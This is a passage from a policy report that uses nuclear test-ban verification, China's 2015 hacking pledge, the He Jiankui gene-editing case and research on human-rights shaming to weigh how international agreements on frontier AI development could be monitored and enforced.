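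Small explosions are harder for the network to detect. It can reliably identify a test of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, which CTBTO (2026) puts at roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb. A country can also hide a test by "decoupling" it, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that a cavity in rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 500-tonne test would then look like a test of 12.5 to 25 tonnes.

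Scientists can sometimes detect much smaller blasts at a known test site, because they can compare new signals with records of earlier explosions there. But they may not be able to tell what caused a faint signal.

### The accusation against China in 2026

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling to hide its tests and was preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. The department had raised concerns about Lop Nur in 2019, but Liang describes DiNanno's statement as the first direct American accusation that China had broken its test-ban obligations. Another official later said the event occurred at 9:18 GMT and had a magnitude of about 2.75.

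On the day of the accusation, the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a comment from a Japanese research institute, also cites his fuller statement of 17 February, in which he said that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at the time the Americans had given. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the CTBTO could not determine their cause with confidence from these data alone.

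The Norwegian seismological foundation NORSAR found a small signal from the same region. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction and so tends to produce strong compressional waves, while an earthquake, in which rock slides along a fault, usually produces stronger shear waves. The signal had the pattern of an explosion, but NORSAR warned that earthquakes can look like this too, especially when the data come mainly from one good station. It could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

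China called the charge "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own testing. It did not claim a right to test, and it urged all five original nuclear powers to renew their moratorium. In July, China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) celebrated 30 years of the Chinese moratorium as a sign of restraint and responsibility. If the accusation is true, China has secretly broken the test ban while publicly praising it, much as the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons.

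The monitoring would still have limited what China could gain. The National Academies study found that explosions below 100 tonnes are useful mainly for safety tests and simple low-yield weapons. Tests between 100 and 1,000 tonnes could help improve designs and prove compact warheads, so the alleged preparations for larger tests are more serious than the 2020 event. With AI, a violation too small for outsiders to identify might still be very dangerous.

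American policy has made the accusation less persuasive abroad. On 30 October 2025, a little over three months before DiNanno's speech, Trump said he had ordered tests of nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order was unclear, as Lewis and Stein (2025) discuss in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*. Trump gave it to the Department of War, although the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and some people thought he meant missiles. DiNanno mentioned the order immediately before accusing China. The National Interest's *Nuclear Test Ban* warns that if the United States withdrew its signature from the treaty, it would lose much of its credibility when complaining about violations and make it easier for China and Russia to test.

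On 30 September 2026 the United States set off its own underground explosion, using chemical explosives. The official aim was to improve detection of low-yield nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) reports that the blast took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled test.

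The Trump administration has meanwhile turned to private diplomacy, as Thatcher and Bush did with Gorbachev. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had been holding quiet talks with China about its growing arsenal and its compliance with the test ban. The report appeared on 25 September, while President Xi Jinping was visiting Washington. By 6 October the administration was pressing for the two countries to allow visits to each other's nuclear sites, as Atwood and Winkie reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026). Visits could help settle the dispute over the 2020 event only if the Americans had access to the tunnels at Lop Nur, and China would presumably want to see the American test site in Nevada in return.

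## China's 2015 pledge to stop stealing trade secrets by hacking

In September 2015 China and the United States each promised not to hack companies to steal trade secrets for the benefit of other companies. No court could enforce the promise, and no inspectors checked whether it was kept. Chinese hacking fell steeply around that time, but three years later American officials said China was violating the pledge. In one respect hacking is more like AI development than nuclear testing is, because it depends on software and skilled people that outsiders cannot easily see.

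### Theft for companies and spying for governments

The pledge covered only the theft of trade secrets by hacking. In 2010, for example, Westinghouse, an American nuclear company, was building four power plants in China with a Chinese state-owned company. American prosecutors allege that a Chinese army officer stole Westinghouse's designs for the plants' pipes and executives' emails about its dealings with that company. A competitor could use the designs without paying for them, and the emails could help the state-owned company negotiate with Westinghouse.

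Neither country gave up stealing secrets for its government's own purposes. In 2014 and 2015 hackers took the records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office. American officials blamed China, but James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said you had to "kind of salute" the Chinese for it.

The distinction suited the United States. President Barack Obama said that his government did not hack for commercial gain, so by his account it gave up nothing by making the pledge. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 indicated that American intelligence had spied on Brazil's state oil company, but officials insisted that they did not pass such secrets to American businesses. Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said About Chinese Economic Espionage* points out that the two countries banned only theft meant to give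 companies a competitive advantage. Both wanted to remain free to steal intellectual property for other reasons.

China had more to lose from the pledge, because its companies could use the stolen secrets. Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat* cites an independent commission's estimate that intellectual property theft costs the American economy more than $300 billion a year, with China responsible for 50 to 80 percent. That estimate includes theft by means other than hacking, and it measures American losses rather than Chinese gains.

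### A security company names an army unit

For years American officials complained about Chinese hacking without publishing much evidence. In February 2013 Mandiant, an American company that investigates computer break-ins, published some in *APT1* (2013), which describes a group of hackers that had broken into 141 organisations in 20 industries since 2006. The group kept access to a victim's network for an average of 356 days and took 6.5 terabytes of data from one organisation in ten months.

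Mandiant concluded that the hackers were Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, which worked from a 12-storey building in Shanghai. It had observed them logging in 1,905 times to the computers they used for their attacks. The keyboard was set up for simplified Chinese in 97 percent of these sessions, and almost all the internet addresses were in China. The only alternative Mandiant could think of was that another large, secret organisation of Chinese speakers was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

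All the evidence was unclassified. Mcwhorter (2013), in *Mandiant Exposes APT1*, explained that without a firm link to China, people could always dismiss the break-ins as uncoordinated crime. Mandiant also released more than 3,000 technical clues, such as the names of websites the hackers used, so that other companies could search their own networks. Mandiant sold protection against hackers and stood to gain from the publicity, but the heads of both congressional intelligence committees said its findings matched what they already knew. Outsiders had waited more than fourteen years for comparable evidence about the anthrax at Sverdlovsk.

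China called the accusation irresponsible and unprofessional. Obama raised the matter with President Xi Jinping in June 2013, just as Snowden's leaks were drawing attention to American hacking. The leaks made it easier for China to accuse the United States of hypocrisy.

### From criminal charges to a promise

In May 2014 the American government went beyond criticism and charged five officers of Unit 61398 with 31 counts, including economic espionage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* names six victims, including Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and a trade union involved in trade disputes with China. Tandon (2014) reported in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* that China summoned the American ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues. The officers were unlikely to stand trial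 because China would not hand them over.

In April 2015 Obama gave his government the power to freeze the assets of people and companies involved in serious hacking. By late summer newspapers were reporting that he might use it against Chinese companies, just before Xi's first state visit to Washington. On 16 September Obama called the alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Segal and Laskai write that Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's most senior officials, to negotiate before sanctions could spoil the visit.

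Obama and Xi announced the result on 25 September. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give companies a competitive advantage. The two governments would hold talks twice a year and set up a hotline, but they agreed on no penalty for violations. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) also includes a broader statement, which doesn't mention hacking, that governments should not support the theft of trade secrets for this purpose.

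China did not admit wrongdoing. In *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (White House, 2015), Xi said China "strongly opposes and combats the theft of commercial secrets". Obama answered a question about sanctions by asking whether actions would follow the words. The Los Angeles Times' *Obama, China's Xi agree to curb economic cyberspying* (2015) described his remarks as a new threat of sanctions.

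The rule spread quickly. In November the leaders of the G20 (2015), a group of large economies that includes China, affirmed in almost the same words that no country should steal trade secrets by hacking. Obama said the United States had drafted the text, according to the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*. China made similar agreements with Britain, Canada and Australia. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, this looked like the start of a norm cascade, although it had taken an American threat to get China to agree.

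### How far the hacking fell

The best public figures come from FireEye, a security company that bought Mandiant at the end of 2013. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) reports 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Of these break-ins, 182 were in the United States. Segal and Laskai put the monthly count at about 60 in February 2013. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 for April 2014 and fewer than five for May 2016.

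If FireEye had counted each break-in only in the month it began, the 262 break-ins over 40 months would average about 6.5 a month. The peak above 70 suggests that it counted every break-in still under way each month. The monthly count would therefore fall when hackers broke in less often, but also when victims discovered them and shut them out.

FireEye could see only part of the world's networks, mainly those of its own customers, and inferred who was responsible from clues such as working hours and language settings. It also counted attacks on governments, which the pledge allowed. And a fall in detected break-ins could mean the hackers had become harder to detect.

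Still, the fall was probably real. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, had access to far more data than FireEye did. In November 2018, according to Reuters, he said attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the agreement, even though he was accusing China of violating it.

The theft may never have stopped completely. In June 2016 private security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its word (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.*, 2016). But a senior American official was not ready to declare that China was fully complying, according to NDTV. FireEye had seen 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan since the pledge. Between August 2015 and March 2016 one of them gathered files on navigation software at an American technology company,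 apparently to copy them. Either an army or a competitor could use such software, so FireEye could not tell whether such a theft would break the pledge without knowing who would use the files.

### Why it fell

FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. So the pledge can't have caused the decline, though it may have helped keep the numbers low.

Exposure alone seems to have achieved little. In the 14 months after Mandiant named Unit 61398, FireEye's count rose from about 60 to more than 70. FireEye may just have been detecting more after it bought Mandiant, and Snowden's leaks weakened the American case. But if exposure had been enough, the count should have begun to fall in 2013.

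The criminal charges fit the timing better, since they came in May 2014, just after the highest count FCW reports. They were partly naming and shaming, with more detail and authority than a private company could offer. They also showed that Washington was willing to damage relations with Beijing over the issue, which made later penalties more believable. FireEye thinks Beijing probably took the charges more seriously than many Americans did.

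The threat of sanctions came too late to have started the decline, but it is the most likely reason for the pledge. Meng went to Washington only after newspapers had reported the threat. FireEye also noticed a further drop in hacking before Xi's visit, possibly a deliberate one to avoid bad publicity. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant, listed the sanctions threat among the causes of the improvement.

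Xi had his own reasons to control the hackers. From early 2013 he led a campaign against corruption, whose targets included officials who used state resources for private ends. According to the American charges, Unit 61398 had assigned one officer to build a "secret" database about the steel industry for a state-owned company. A leader who wanted the army to prepare for war might not want its hackers working for companies. At the end of 2015 Xi moved the army's cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force. This formal change came after most of the decline in hacking, but the army had been preparing for reform well before then.

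FireEye found no coordinated change in the hacking groups' methods. Some carried on as before, while one stopped attacking American organisations and turned to Taiwan, India and Japan. This makes it less likely that Xi gave a single order. It is still possible, because FireEye doubted that the government controlled all the groups equally, so some may not have followed an order.

Nobody has published the kind of interviews with Chinese officials that Johnston used to study the nuclear test ban. On timing alone, Xi's reforms and the American charges together best explain the decline in hacking, and the threat of sanctions explains why China made a written pledge. The case offers little evidence that condemnation without a threat would have had the same effect.

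### The theft returns

In November 2018 Joyce said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement and, according to Bloomberg, that its behaviour had worsened over the previous year. Several security companies had also reported new attacks on American firms. A year earlier, prosecutors had charged three employees of a Chinese security company with hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and Trimble, a maker of satellite navigation equipment.

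Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the lull. One is that Beijing never intended to stop and was already moving the work from the army, whose hackers were easy to notice, to more skilled operators in the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In this account, the lull lasted while the new operation got under way, and China got diplomatic credit for it. The other is that China kept the agreement while it valued good relations with Washington, then lost interest as President Donald Trump imposed tariffs, restricted Chinese investment and blocked Chinese telecommunications companies.

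The 2017 charges count somewhat against the second explanation. Prosecutors said one theft from Trimble took place in January 2016, four months after the pledge and two years before the main tariffs, but they did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering it. Segal and Laskai note that Chinese attacks in Southeast Asia increased even as attacks on American networks declined. That increase is hard to explain if the government had come to think stealing trade secrets was wrong, but much of it may have been political spying, which the pledge didn't cover.

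If the second explanation is right, the agreement worked as a bargain and failed when China stopped benefiting from it. Once Washington was penalising China for other reasons, Beijing had less to lose from being caught hacking, because much of the goodwill it was protecting was already gone. If Chinese officials had internalised a norm against stealing trade secrets, it should have survived the trade war.

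Foreign condemnation continued without much visible effect. In July 2021 the United States, Britain, the European Union and NATO publicly criticised China over the hacking of Microsoft's email servers. The Americans charged four more Chinese citizens the same day but imposed no sanctions. *State-sponsored economic cyberespionage and the risk to nations' prosperity*, a briefing note for a later G20 summit, concluded that the threat was greater than ever. In March 2025 the American intelligence agencies assessed that China had stolen hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property from companies in Asia, Europe and North America to overcome technological obstacles. They gave no yearly figures, so the public cannot compare the current level with the peak of 2014.

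Even so, China has not claimed a right to steal trade secrets. It denies the accusations, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, and accuses the United States of hacking too.

### Promises about AI development

Mandiant could expose Unit 61398 because the hackers left traces on their victims' computers, and the victims hired Mandiant to investigate. A secret training run need not leave traces on anyone else's computers. Private investigators would have a better chance of catching a government that stole an AI model from a foreign company. The 2015 pledge would forbid that theft if the government meant to help a rival company, but not if it wanted the model for its army.

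A pledge that depends on intent is particularly hard to check. If the 2026 talks on AI between the United States and China led to a promise not to develop AI for aggressive purposes, each side could describe almost any project as defensive. A limit on the computation used in training would at least give inspectors something to measure.

In 2015 the United States had a threat it could use against China, and Xi did not want to jeopardize his state visit. For AI, the United States might use access to advanced chips as leverage, but it already restricts China's access to them. If those restrictions would stay in place whatever China did, they would give it no reason to comply. China can also put pressure on the United States. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need, and the United States made concessions in the trade truce that followed. China could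 use the same threat against an American AI project, but only if it knew about the project and was willing to stop its own.

Segal and Laskai call the lull in Chinese hacking a three-year hiatus. A similar pause in frontier AI would help people who want more time for safety research. But stolen trade secrets do their damage gradually, so the United States could discover that the hacking had resumed and respond. If a government secretly resumed training after three years and built superintelligence, other governments might have no chance to respond.

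## The gene-edited babies of 2018

Advocates of AI restraint often cite a case from 2018 to show that China can follow a worldwide moral norm. A Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. The United States had threatened China with sanctions over hacking in 2015, but nobody made such a threat in this case.

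Heritable gene editing means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo and then using it to start a pregnancy. The child may pass the change on to later generations.

### The rules before November 2018

China already prohibited heritable editing, but the penalties were weak. The Library of Congress's *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018) describes two sets of rules. A 2001 regulation required fertility clinics to follow standards that banned genetically manipulating embryos for reproduction, and clinics that broke them risked a fine of up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,300). Ethics guidelines from 2003 let scientists edit embryos in the laboratory for up to 14 days after fertilisation but not implant them, and set no penalties. The criminal law did not mention gene editing.

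Chinese scientists used their freedom to do laboratory research. In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University edited embryos that could not have developed into babies, in order to study an inherited blood disease. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, write that most Western scientists disapproved and that *Nature* and *Science* rejected the team's paper. Qiu Renzong, a leading Chinese bioethicist, defended the experiment because nobody intended a pregnancy, though he wanted heritable editing prohibited. Later that year the organisers of an international summit, including members from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, took much the same position.

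### From breakthrough to scandal

In June 2016, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, began a project to disable CCR5, a gene that helps HIV enter cells. According to the official investigation, summarised in Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019), he used a forged ethics certificate to recruit eight couples in which the man had HIV. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so other people took the blood tests in the men's place. One woman gave birth to twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, in October 2018, and another had a baby the following year.

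The medical case for the edits was poor. There were already many other ways to protect people from HIV, as critics told Michigan Public (2018). The edits also failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, so it is unclear whether the girls are immune.

MIT Technology Review broke the story on 25 November 2018, after its reporter found documents in a Chinese clinical trial registry. He Jiankui posted videos announcing the births the same day, just before a second international summit opened in Hong Kong. The next morning the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, called the births a "historic breakthrough" on its website. The China Media Project (2018) reported that several Chinese news sites shared the article before it disappeared. Teng (2018) reported in Caixin, a Chinese news magazine, that social media users had also found a 2017 state television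 programme celebrating He Jiankui.

The story changed within a day, when 122 scientists, mostly in China, posted a letter on the social media site Weibo that called the experiment "crazy" and warned that the genetic changes could enter the human gene pool. Quartz's *More than 100 Chinese scientists have condemned the CRISPR baby experiment as "crazy"* translates the letter, which also calls the experiment "a strike at the reputation and development of China's science". The signatories asked the government to investigate and to pass laws on gene editing. Braun and Meacham (2019) note in *The trust game* that scientists, ethicists and policymakers abroad almost unanimously condemned the work.

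By 29 November the government had ordered the research to stop. Xu Nanping, a vice minister of science and technology, called the work "shocking and unacceptable" (Sherman, 2018, *China Stops Controversial Human Gene-Editing Program*).

### Prison and new laws

Guangdong province published its preliminary findings on 21 January 2019, and the university dismissed He Jiankui the same day. On 30 December, a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports that one colleague received two years and another a suspended 18-month sentence. MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui faces three years in prison for CRISPR babies* (2019) reports that the trial was secret and that the punishment included a lifetime ban from reproductive medicine.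 His fine was 100 times the maximum for a clinic under the 2001 regulation.

China then tightened its laws. Article 1009 of the civil code, adopted on 28 May 2020 and in force from January 2021, covers research on human genes and embryos. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* quotes its requirement that such research not "endanger human health, offend ethics and morals, or harm public interests". An amendment to the criminal law followed on 26 December 2020. From 1 March 2021, it made implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal a crime. According to Legal Era, the penalties are up to three years in prison for serious cases and three to seven years for the worst, with fines in both.

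The ethics rules changed more slowly. In February 2023 the health and science authorities widened ethical review to cover more research on new technologies, including gene editing. Under national guidelines issued in July 2024, any clinical research on heritable editing is "irresponsible and not allowed" at present, but China might consider it once scientists have resolved the safety problems, weighed the alternatives and won broad public agreement. Zou and colleagues think the guidelines sound friendlier to innovation than earlier policies did.

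### Why China punished him

Officials had several reasons to act. All of them favoured punishment, which makes it hard to say how much each one mattered.

In 2015 many Western scientists objected to Huang's experiment, but many Chinese ethicists did not, and China kept the research legal. In 2018 Chinese scientists agreed with the foreign critics, and the government acted within days. The two cases are not fully comparable, since Huang apparently broke no Chinese rule and his experiment produced no babies. But the different responses suggest that foreign criticism has more effect in China when Chinese experts share it.

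Embarrassment abroad probably still affected the timing. The scandal broke just before a summit in Hong Kong, when much of the world's scientific press was about to arrive. The article's deletion also suggests that someone in the state media quickly realised that a source of national pride had become a liability.

The Chinese public was more divided. What's on Weibo's *The Controversial Case of the Chinese Gene-Edited Baby Twins* reports that one hashtag about the babies had 1.6 billion views within days. Most commenters wanted to know why the scientist was still free, but some popular comments called him a pioneer. The anger may not have lasted. In *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*, Li (2026) surveyed 1,080 people and found that awareness of the case ranged from 12 percent among the least educated to 44 percent among those with a master's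 degree or more. Li still describes the new criminal offences as a response to public concern. Expert concern seems a better explanation, because experts had asked for legislation from the start.

Chinese biologists had a strong professional reason to condemn the experiment. They needed to publish in foreign journals and collaborate with foreign laboratories. The 122 signatories also complained that the scandal was unfair to colleagues who followed the rules. Scientists can also punish one another without a court. Greely (2019), a law professor at Stanford, argued that the profession needed to ruin He Jiankui's career, though not necessarily forever. Greely compared the case with that of Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean researcher who lost his post and all his grants after fraudulently claiming to have cloned human embryos.

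The government also had an interest in controlling a researcher who had forged documents and evaded its rules. Blaming one man protected institutions that had failed to notice what he was doing. The investigators said he had acted for "personal fame and gain" and raised the money himself, although documents that journalists uncovered in February 2019 suggested that public money may have helped fund the work. Sixth Tone's *Can China's New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?* reports that many Chinese lawyers thought the court had stretched a law meant for dangerous medical procedures. They also asked whether he should bear all the blame for what looked like a wider failure of oversight. The article interprets the prosecution as a message of zero tolerance.

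The demands of Chinese scientists and the state's interest in control are probably enough to explain the punishment, while foreign criticism made it faster and perhaps harsher. Foreign opinion may also have mattered earlier, because Chinese scientists had helped draw up the international standards that they later accused He Jiankui of breaking. Historians have no record of what senior officials said to each other about the case, so this judgment rests on timing and public statements.

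### A weak analogy with AI

China punished a man who had defied its rules, but it did not give up any programme of its own. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a Chinese company that secretly trained a model Beijing had forbidden. The case suggests that Beijing would punish such a company severely. This matters because critics of an AI treaty often doubt that China would enforce one at home. The case is much weaker evidence that Beijing would forbid such models at all.

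The ban on gene-edited babies also did not restrict China's main ambitions in gene editing. Li describes the technology as a strategic priority for medicine, agriculture and industry, and scientists in mainland China had registered more than 20 clinical trials of the gene-editing tool CRISPR by 2023. Most of these applications don't involve embryos. A limit on frontier AI, by contrast, would restrict the part of AI that governments want most.

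There was little demand for gene-edited babies. Eight couples joined the experiment, and one dropped out. Most parents who carry a serious genetic disease can already test their embryos and implant an unaffected one. AI companies, by contrast, have far more customers to lose, and their investors expect large profits.

He Jiankui's experiments were easier to discover than a secret AI project would be, because he wanted recognition for his work. A government training an AI model for military use would have no reason to announce it. Even so, the experiments ran from March 2017 to November 2018 without the authorities stopping them. A few foreign scientists knew about the work before the public did. Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018 and expressed disapproval but did not make the pregnancy public, according to emails obtained by the Associated Press.

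Medical research in China still has trouble with disclosure. *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) reported in July that a leading medical university was investigating a young girl's death. The trial was meant to treat the girl, not to edit embryos. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* reports that her condition had not been life-threatening and that she died the year before.

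AI researchers could try to put the same kind of pressure on their colleagues, and some Chinese scientists have signed warnings about superintelligence. But the biologists who condemned He Jiankui were criticising an outlier whose methods they did not need for their own research. Many AI researchers would have to condemn their employers' main work, which would be much harder.

### The promise of human enhancement

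A defender of the analogy can reply that editing humans could bring enormous gains. A country with healthier, stronger or more intelligent people might have a richer economy and a better army, yet no state has openly tried to produce such people. Zou and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 96 countries in which 70 had policies against heritable editing and none allowed it. The Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but had not obtained approval from the Russian authorities. AI Impacts lists human genetic engineering as a plausible case of restraint but has not investigated it.

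This is a serious reply, because the restraint extends to China, Russia and the United States, and no worldwide treaty requires it. But it is unclear how strongly any of these governments has been tempted. Nobody yet knows how to edit an embryo to make a much more intelligent person, since intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, most of which have tiny effects. Any benefit would also take a long time to arrive. Suppose a government gives each year's benefits 0.9 times the weight of the previous year's. It would then value a benefit 25 years away, when an edited child might be starting a career, at a small fraction of the same benefit today:

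0.9^25 ≈ 0.07

A benefit from AI two years away would keep 81 percent of its value. Rivals would also have decades to copy a programme of human enhancement, so it is unlikely to bring the sudden, lasting dominance that some people expect from superintelligence.

The word "openly" matters too, because outsiders would find it hard to rule out a small secret programme, just as the Chinese authorities failed to notice He Jiankui's. In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then US director of national intelligence, wrote that China had run tests on its soldiers in the hope of enhancing their abilities. He published no evidence, and the claim did not concern embryos.

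### American companies test the norm

The norm may soon face a stronger test, because the technology is improving. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) describes an experiment with base editing, a newer technique that often works better than earlier forms of CRISPR and may make it possible to engineer embryos. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the researchers edited embryos at the single-cell stage.

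Many scientists never meant their objection to be permanent. The organisers of the 2018 summit thought clinical trials were still too risky, but said it was time to define a responsible path towards them. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". This kind of norm depends on agreement about when a technology is safe enough, and people who want to use it have an incentive to say it already is.

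He Jiankui left prison in April 2022, and China let him return to research. In 2023 he proposed editing embryos to protect people against Alzheimer's disease. He planned to start with mice and human embryos unsuitable for pregnancy, and said he would need government permission. China has nevertheless kept its ban on implanting edited embryos.

Since 2025, the more organised challenge has come from the United States. Cathy Tie, a former partner of He Jiankui, co-founded Manhattan Genomics to work on correcting disease genes in embryos. Another start-up, Preventive, announced about $30 million in funding to research whether heritable editing can be made safe. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, its backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and it had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Neither company had announced a pregnancy by the end of 2025. In May 2025, gene therapy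 societies and an industry group called for a ten-year international moratorium.

The New Atlantis' *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming* argues that the race for AI dominance is ending the West's monopoly on shaping the world's bioethical norms, and it treats China as a challenger. But China's law on embryo editing is firmer than America's. In most states, American scientists can edit embryos in the laboratory with private money. Since December 2015, Congress has used spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. This blocks the legal route to such a pregnancy but does not create a specific crime, as China has done.

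Other countries are still tightening their rules. On 17 July 2026 Japan banned implanting edited embryos, with penalties of up to ten years in prison, a fine of 10 million yen, or both, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. But a company can move to a country with weaker laws. If an American company produced a healthy child that way, Chinese scientists could reasonably ask why they should keep waiting.

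## How China's government and citizens respond to foreign condemnation

He Jiankui's case suggested that foreign criticism has more effect in China when Chinese experts share it. There is more evidence on human rights, because foreigners have criticised China's record for decades and researchers have tried to measure the results. Human rights are also a harder test than gene editing, because the critics want the Communist Party to change its own conduct.

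### What governments do after criticism

*Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton, 2008), one of the broadest studies, covers 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. Hafner-Burton counted criticism from Amnesty International, *Newsweek*, *The Economist* and the UN Commission on Human Rights, then looked at how each government behaved the following year. She separated political terror, such as killings, torture and disappearances, from violations of political rights, such as rigged elections.

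Governments often improved political rights after the criticism, but in Hafner-Burton's main statistical model the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and it became clear only in some of the additional tests. Governments rarely stopped political terror and sometimes committed more of it. Democracies responded no better than dictatorships.

She offers two explanations for the mixed result. One is that a president can pass an election law more easily than control every police officer. The other is that some rulers make an easy concession and then use violence to cancel it out. In the 1990s the Nigerian dictator Sani Abacha responded to foreign pressure by holding local elections, while his forces terrorised people to keep them from voting.

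None of this proves that criticism makes governments more violent, because critics tend to choose governments that are already violent, and those governments might have behaved worse without criticism. Other researchers have reached different results. *When Is the Pen Truly Mighty?* (Hendrix and Wong, 2012) found that dictatorships are more sensitive to foreign criticism than democracies, because their citizens have few other ways to learn about abuses. According to openDemocracy, a study of more than 400 activities by human rights organisations found that public criticism changes what states do, "but only under the right conditions".

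Snyder (2019) concluded that social science offers only tenuous support for shaming. One of his examples is the Trump administration's separation of migrant children from their parents, which drew intense condemnation with what he calls unimpressive results. This seems a little harsh, since President Trump signed an order in June 2018 to end the general practice. But the pressure came largely from American voters, politicians and courts, so the case is weak evidence of whether foreigners can shame the United States.

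### Criticism from friends and from rivals

The political scientist Rochelle Terman thinks the source of criticism matters at least as much as its content. Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, tested this by analysing 41,066 recommendations from the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments take turns answering questions about their human rights. Other governments make the recommendations, and the country under review says publicly which ones it accepts.

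Governments went easier on their friends and were more likely to accept criticism from them. Terman and Voeten measured friendship partly by how similarly two countries voted at the UN. When that similarity was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between pairs of countries, a government was 6 percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation, and 8 points more likely to accept the most demanding ones. These comparisons account for each recommendation's subject and severity. In one review, China accepted a recommendation from Mali but not a similar one from South Korea.

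A government that accepts a recommendation is only promising to follow it, and the study did not measure whether governments kept their promises. Countries may also accept a friendly country's recommendation because they already planned to follow it. Participation in the reviews is voluntary, and the United States did not attend its own in November 2025.

Terman told UChicago News that a government that ignores a friend's criticism may damage a relationship it values, while it can dismiss a rival's criticism as a smear. Leaders often gain support at home by defying foreign critics, and can look weak if they give in. Because criticising a rival is less risky than criticising a friend, governments shame each other most where it is least likely to help. In Public Seminar, Terman gives the example of Senator Ted Cruz, who proposed in 2014 to rename the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington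 after the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo. Some people in China responded by suggesting that the American embassy's street be renamed after Edward Snowden.

If the same holds for AI, the United States and China are badly placed to shame each other. Britain, Japan or the Netherlands might have more influence on an American project, and Brazil, Pakistan or Malaysia on a Chinese one, but they would have to risk trade, investment or military protection to use that influence.

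### Experiments on Chinese citizens

Research on governments does not show what ordinary people think when foreigners criticise their country. In *Citizens and Condemnation* (2018), Jamie Gruffydd-Jones, a political scientist at the University of Kent, studied this with an online survey of 1,200 people in China in February 2016. The questions were about women's rights because more sensitive subjects could have put respondents at risk. Women's rights were also topical, as the authorities had detained several feminist activists the year before and had just forced a well-known women's legal centre to close.

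He randomly divided respondents into three groups. One group read no criticism. The other two read that a spokeswoman had criticised China the day before, saying, "The Chinese government must improve the rights of women in China." She represented the United States in one version and the African Union in the other. Respondents then rated how far they agreed that women's rights in China were not good enough, and said whether they would sign a petition calling for improvements.

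American criticism backfired. Agreement that women's rights were not good enough was about 6.6 percentage points lower among people who read it than among those who read nothing, and willingness to sign the petition was about 7.7 points lower. Criticism from the African Union, a neutral critic, had no measurable effect on people's views of women's rights.

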